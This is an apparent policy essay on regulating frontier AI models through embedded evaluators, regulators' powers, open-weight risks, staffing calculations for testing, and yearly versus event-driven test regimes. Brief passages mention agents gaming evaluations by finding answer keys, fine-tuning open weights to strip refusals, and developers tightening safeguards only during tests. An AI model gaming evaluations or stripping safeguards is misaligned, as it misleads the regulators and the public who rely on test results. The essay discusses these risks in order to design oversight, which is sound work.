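| Who chooses them | The regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
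| What they can see | The bank's records, by law | Most of what the company's risk assessors see, by agreement | Selected models, records and staff, by agreement |
| Who learns the findings | The bank and its regulators, mostly in confidence | The public, with narrow redactions | The public, with wider restrictions that vary by assessor |
| What they can compel | Corrections and penalties, through their agency | Nothing | Nothing |

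Evaluators influence companies mainly by publishing their findings, whereas examiners can give banks orders and keep most of their findings secret. But the public rarely learns what an examiner found until a bank has failed, and a company can ignore an evaluator's critical report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. An AI regulator could combine the two approaches by giving embedded evaluators a legal right of access and a duty to report serious faults to it, while leaving them free to publish.

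The number of reviewers is another difference. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The Hugging Face investigation supports his objection. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site in total and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Six people can still check a few important claims thoroughly, which is more realistic than reviewing everything.

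### What can follow a bad finding

Returning to an earlier version is often the fastest remedy, as it was with GPT-4o. It works only if the developer has kept that version ready to run and it doesn't have the same fault. For example, going back one version achieves little if testers discover a dangerous skill that several generations of a model have.

The developer can then restrict access, for example by limiting the model to vetted customers, switching off some of its tools or stopping it from working unsupervised for long periods. Stronger safeguards do less harm to legitimate users, but they take time to build and test. A sensible order is to restrict access at once, improve the safeguards, and lift the restrictions when a new test shows that the safeguards work.

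Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from developers. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's programming interface or to the source code. It can also order the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

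The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. Before ordering anything, the Commission can hold a formal dialogue with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. That will often get a result sooner, but in an emergency, what happens in the first few days will still depend on the developer.

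American authorities can also go to court. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may change a company's future behaviour, but it is far too slow to contain a faulty model.

### Weights that nobody can recall

None of these remedies works well on a model whose weights are public. The Commission could order the developer to take the files down, and the large hosting services would probably remove their copies too. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them offline and pass them on. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. A later correction reaches only the people who install it.

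The developer of an open model can't monitor private copies or close an abusive user's account, so the regulator also loses most of the information it would get about a model that runs on the developer's computers. Open models are easier to review in one respect, because any researcher can retest the same weights years later without the developer's permission.

Evaluators therefore have to answer questions before publication that a regulator could otherwise leave until later. They should remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model for the dangerous task as a capable attacker would, and use the best available harness. If the model comes close to a dangerous level under those conditions, better filters won't solve the problem, because an attacker can run the model without them.

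A developer could also offer the model through its own service for a few months before publishing the weights, and watch for misuse and new attacks while it could still withdraw the model. This would delay researchers and small companies that need their own copies, so a regulator might require it only for models near a warning level. Theft has the same effect as publication, so there is good reason to examine a developer's security even when testing a model it doesn't plan to publish.

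### Privacy, secrecy and closeness to the company

Monitoring requires software, and sometimes people, to read private conversations, and most of the conversations they flag will be innocent. A regulator can reduce the intrusion by collecting totals instead of transcripts and by limiting how long developers keep flagged material. Anthropic's ban on showing METR customer data also protects users, but it prevents METR from directly checking whether the company handles misuse by customers properly. Giving METR a small sample with identifying details removed would be a fair compromise, although it wouldn't guarantee anonymity.

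Companies also worry about trade secrets, since an evaluator may work for their competitors too. The concern is legitimate, as METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Anthropic keeps the embedded team's work from METR's other staff, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. OpenAI provides devices and workspace on site. Both measures protect secrets without giving the company control over the conclusions. Redactions are harder to judge, because the same detail can be commercially valuable and essential to a finding. A regulator with the right to read the full report could settle disputes over redactions.

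The risk of evaluators growing too close to the company is harder to remove. An evaluator who shares an office with the staff may start to see problems the way they do, and one who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. Refusing payment removes only part of the risk. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI can still decline to renew it. Bank regulators charge large banks for supervision, but this compromises examiners less because a bank can't dismiss them.

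OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Under American law, senior bank examiners must similarly wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking a job at a bank they examined. A regulator could go further by choosing each developer's evaluators from an approved list and moving them every two or three years. New evaluators would need time to learn a company's systems, so it would make sense to replace only part of a team at a time.

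## The regulator's workload and the value of a common test date

Bank supervisors can plan their work because the banks take the stress test at the same time. An AI regulator that tested each model at release would have to work to the developers' launch dates, and its results would be harder to compare. If it also ran a full evaluation after every update, it could need about as many testers as Britain's AI Security Institute has technical staff. Shorter retests for most updates would make the work manageable and leave time for a yearly exercise that tests all the leading models on the same tasks.

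### What a shared date gives bank supervisors

A supervisor knows less about a bank than the bank's own managers do, but it can compare one bank with another. The shared date makes that comparison fair. All 32 banks in the 2026 test faced the same recession, starting from balance sheets dated the same day, and the Federal Reserve ran them through the same models. If one bank loses twice as large a share of its property loans as another, the difference comes from the banks rather than from how they were tested.

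A common test date also keeps a bank from choosing when it is tested. Given the choice, it would take the test just after raising capital or selling its riskiest loans. It might also want to retake the test after a bad result, and retakes weaken any test. Suppose an AI model that ought to fail has a 20 percent chance of passing by luck. If its developer can submit it three times, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

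The calendar also helps with staffing. Supervisors know months ahead how many capital plans will arrive in April, so they can move people to the stress test for the spring and back to other work afterwards.

Testing at release gives up most of these advantages. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days apart in November 2026. If each had needed a four-week test ending on launch day, the two tests would have overlapped for 20 days. If the regulator had switched to a harder hacking test between the launches, it couldn't have compared the two models' scores. A developer who knew that the harder test was coming could also have rushed its release to be tested under the old one.

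But a common deadline puts everyone under pressure at once. According to Risk.net's *Model validators squeezed by stress test deadlines*, the strict timetable kept banks from properly validating the models used for their stress scenarios. An AI regulator that tested every model in the same month would risk similarly rushed work by developers' safety teams and its own staff.

### How many tests run at once

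Little's law, a standard result about queues, gives the average number of tests in progress:

Tests in progress = tests arriving per week × weeks per test

If six developers each release eight models a year, there are 48 releases to test. If a full evaluation takes four weeks, an average of 48/52 × 4, or about 3.7, tests are under way at once. If each developer also updates its models three times a month, that adds 216 updates a year. Fully evaluating every release and update would raise the average to 264/52 × 4, or about 20.

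The regulator can't staff for the average alone, because releases bunch together. If they arrive at random and every test starts immediately, the number of tests in progress follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of 3.7, five or more tests would be running 31 percent of the time, leaving a regulator with four teams short of staff. Seven or more would be running 8 percent of the time. Real releases may bunch even more, since developers respond to one another.

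Little's law also assumes that the regulator finishes tests as fast as they arrive. With only ten teams, it would complete 130 full evaluations a year while 264 models arrived. After one year, 134 models would be waiting, and the last of them would wait another year for its test to begin. By then its developer would probably have replaced it several times.

### What the existing institutes can handle

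The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, roughly 100 employees in total. If a full evaluation takes a team of five, the 20 simultaneous tests in the example would need about 100 people, roughly the whole institute. The 48 releases alone would need 18 or 19 people.

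Those testers would have no time for anything else, but the institute also does a lot of research. In October 2026, for example, it published a study of whether filtering training data makes open biological models safer, and another of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions. A regulator that dropped such work to keep up with launches would soon be running outdated tests.

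The institute's entire budget comes to £250,000 per evaluation if spread over 264 full evaluations, and nearly £1.4 million if spread over 48. The institute warned in a briefing summarised by MLex that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", so a regulator that tried to test everything might be able to afford only the cheap ones.

For the American institute, CAISI, the available figure is for tests rather than staff. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to an announcement by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), relayed in Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*. If CAISI did most of them in the two years or so after its first agreements with developers, it completed about 20 a year. It would have to more than double that rate to cover the 48 releases, and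 increase it about 13-fold to cover the updates as well. The comparison is rough because the evaluations probably varied a lot in size. Some also covered models that were already public, such as China's open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST lists for April.

The American institute, now called CAISSI, has other duties too. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the tasks of helping industry write voluntary standards, assessing foreign systems and working with defence and intelligence agencies.

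### Ways to reduce the load

Partial retests save the most work. If each of the 216 updates gets a one-week retest and one in twelve then needs a full evaluation, the average number of tests in progress falls from 20 to about nine. If developers ran the partial retests themselves, as in the three-level scheme described earlier, and the regulator repeated one in ten as a check, the regulator's average would fall to between five and six.

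Automated test suites shorten each test. If they cut the partial retest from a week to one working day, the regulator could run all 216 itself and still average only about six tests at once. But automation reduces staff time more than computing costs, and someone still has to check that a good score reflects real skill. An agent can also score well by finding the answer key, and CAISI's research blog has discussed cheating on agent evaluations.

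Countries could share the cost of building these suites. A network of government bodies that CAISI founded in 2024 has agreed on some practices for automated evaluations and listed open questions, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The members could go further and each test a share of the models. That would work only if they trusted each other's results and all had reliable access to the models, which Britain lacked in 2026.

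A developer with billions in revenue could easily pay £250,000 per evaluation, but a charge for each test gives it a reason to describe a large update as a small one. An annual levy based on revenue avoids this problem because the developer pays the same however many changes it reports. Either fee would raise money, but neither would quickly increase the number of people who can run a difficult biology or hacking test.

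Accredited outside testers could take on work at busy times. The regulator should assign them, since a developer that chose its own tester could look for a lenient one. The regulator would also have to repeat some of their tests and keep the most sensitive national-security work for itself. Accreditation would add little capacity at first because the same small group of specialists already does much of the testing. METR has had to skip some models for lack of staff.

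A notice period before release would let the regulator plan some of its work, as bank supervisors can, though it wouldn't reduce the total. If developers had to book a full evaluation two months ahead, the regulator would know in advance that November would be busy and could bring in outside testers. Without notice, even a short queue causes trouble. A four-week test takes 28 of the 30 days requested in the American executive order, so a three-day wait for a free team would cause a missed deadline. Two months' notice would be far too long for routine updates, which a developer could report when it runs the partial retest.

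### The British proposal for a common test

Companies that buy AI models also duplicate each other's tests. Each British bank checks a model such as Claude or GPT for itself, with no shared benchmark. Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank and the government's "champion" for AI in financial services, has proposed a common, independent test of the general-purpose models that banks use, according to FStech's *UK weighs standardised testing regime for bank AI models*. She describes it as a "fail-safe" on top of the banks' own controls.

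Common tests could greatly reduce the total work. If 50 banks checked the same five models and spent a week on each, that would take 250 weeks of work, while five common tests of four weeks each would take 20. Every bank would still have to check how it used the models, because a test of the model alone can't show whether a bank's customer-service agent gives bad advice.

It's unclear who would run the test. Rees called the AI Security Institute the "most obvious body", and *Why the UK is Mulling a Centralised Testing Regime for Banking AI*, in The Global Treasurer, describes it as the frontrunner. But according to FStech, a government spokesperson told the Financial Times that ministers were not exploring expanding the institute's remit to cover assurance or testing of third-party models. The spokesperson's statement is the better guide to what will happen.

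By July 2026 the idea had become more modest. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) recommends that the industry explore a voluntary scheme in which qualified assessors check AI providers against agreed standards, such as those for cybersecurity and reliability. Regulators might then accept a certificate as evidence of basic checks. The plan gives the recommendation medium priority and sets no expiry date for certificates.

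A certificate would need an expiry date. In October 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, told lenders that their monitoring of AI models was "not frequent enough". If banks could rely on a certificate indefinitely, they might check even less often. The certificate should name the exact version tested and lapse after a material change.

### The Bank of England's exercises

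The Bank of England is also planning shared exercises, but they test how the financial system would cope with AI rather than the AI models themselves. Its Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test in 2027 will include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The stress test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to disruption and restore services. The authorities have scheduled a separate exercise for December 2026 to practise coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once.

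The Bank of England is considering an AI crisis for its next system-wide exploratory scenario but had not decided by October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). These exercises examine how banks, investors and other firms react to the same shock. The current one, on private markets, includes a fall in the value of AI companies. Since it began, regulators have become more worried about cyberattacks and about trading agents that all react in the same way. An exercise that takes more than a year can become outdated before it ends, even if it covers the whole system.

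The Bank of England's reason for testing firms together also applies to AI models. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that frontier AI is deepening the connections between financial firms through shared technologies and providers. A test of one bank can't show what happens when its competitors lose the same supplier on the same day. If an attack defeats one AI model's safeguards, testing that model alone can't show whether the attack also works on every competing model, which would leave customers with no safe alternative.

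### A purely annual or a purely event-driven regime

The table compares the regimes in the invented example. It assumes 12 leading models in the yearly test and five people per team, and it counts only the time spent testing.

| Regime | Weeks of testing a year | Average tests in progress | Testers needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly test of 12 leading models | 48 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Full evaluation of every release and update | 1,056 | 20.3 | 102 |
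| Full evaluation of releases, partial retest of updates, and a full evaluation after one update in 12 | 480 | 9.2 | 46 |
| The same, plus the yearly test | 528 | 10.2 | 51 |

A purely annual regime needs about a tenth of the testing time of the third regime in the table, and it never delays a launch. Developers would know the test date long in advance. The regulator could spend months preparing difficult new tasks and hiring specialists, then examine each model far more closely than it could in a hurried test before release. A small country with 20 testers might reasonably prefer one excellent test a year to 100 superficial ones.

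A common annual test date fails for AI models because a model could do harm before its first test. A model released at a random point in the year would go untested for six months on average, and at the recent pace the lead in general capability would change about four times in that period. A developer could also launch a risky model the day after the test and avoid the next one for nearly a year. If the model's weights were public, the result would come too late to prevent harm.

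An event-driven regime focuses work on models that have changed, so unchanged models take up little time. Its results describe the version people are about to use, and the regulator gets them in time to stop a release. If the regulator had to choose between this regime and yearly testing, the event-driven one would be better for preventing serious harm, because even a well-designed yearly comparison can come too late to prevent an attack.

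But a regime that tests models only in response to events depends on someone noticing and reporting those events, and developers have reasons to report too few. It also produces separate results from different months and different versions of each test, so a regulator could pass every model and still fail to see that safeguards were weakening across the industry, or that one company had fallen well behind the others.

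### Combining the two

The regulator could use tests at release and after material changes to decide whether a particular version is safe enough to use, and a yearly exercise to compare the companies and measure the industry's progress. In the example, the yearly exercise adds only about 10 percent to the regulator's work.

The regulator can avoid the rush that the banks' validators faced by setting a single date for the model versions and spreading out the tests. On that date, each developer would record the hash of its most capable public model and keep that version available with its settings and safeguards. The regulator could then test the 12 models over 12 weeks, running four tests at a time instead of 12. Bank stress tests already work this way to some extent, since the Federal Reserve publishes its results six months after the jump-off date.

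The regulator should test every model on the same new tasks, with the same harness and computing budget. It should also run the most important tests with the best harness it can find for each model, and publish the two sets of scores separately. Including one model from the previous year's exercise would show how much of any change in scores came from harder tasks. To test safeguards, the testers could try every attack that succeeded against one model on all the others.

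A developer that knows the test date in advance might tighten its filters for the test and loosen them a week later. To prevent this, the regulator could announce the date afterwards, for example by asking on 1 October for the version that each company was offering on a randomly chosen day in September. Developers would need to keep records and copies of every recent version, which would take some storage.

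The exercise shouldn't automatically restrict a model, or it could become as slow as the bank test. A worrying result should prompt a full evaluation of the company's current model, which the regulator could act on. By the end of the 12 weeks of testing, the lead would probably have changed once or twice, so some of the tested versions would already be out of date. They would still be good enough for comparing how seriously the companies take safety.

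Some developers, particularly foreign ones, might refuse to take part. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the regulator can test the model without permission. Otherwise the regulator could test it through ordinary customer accounts and mark the results as less certain, which would give the developer a reason to cooperate the following year.
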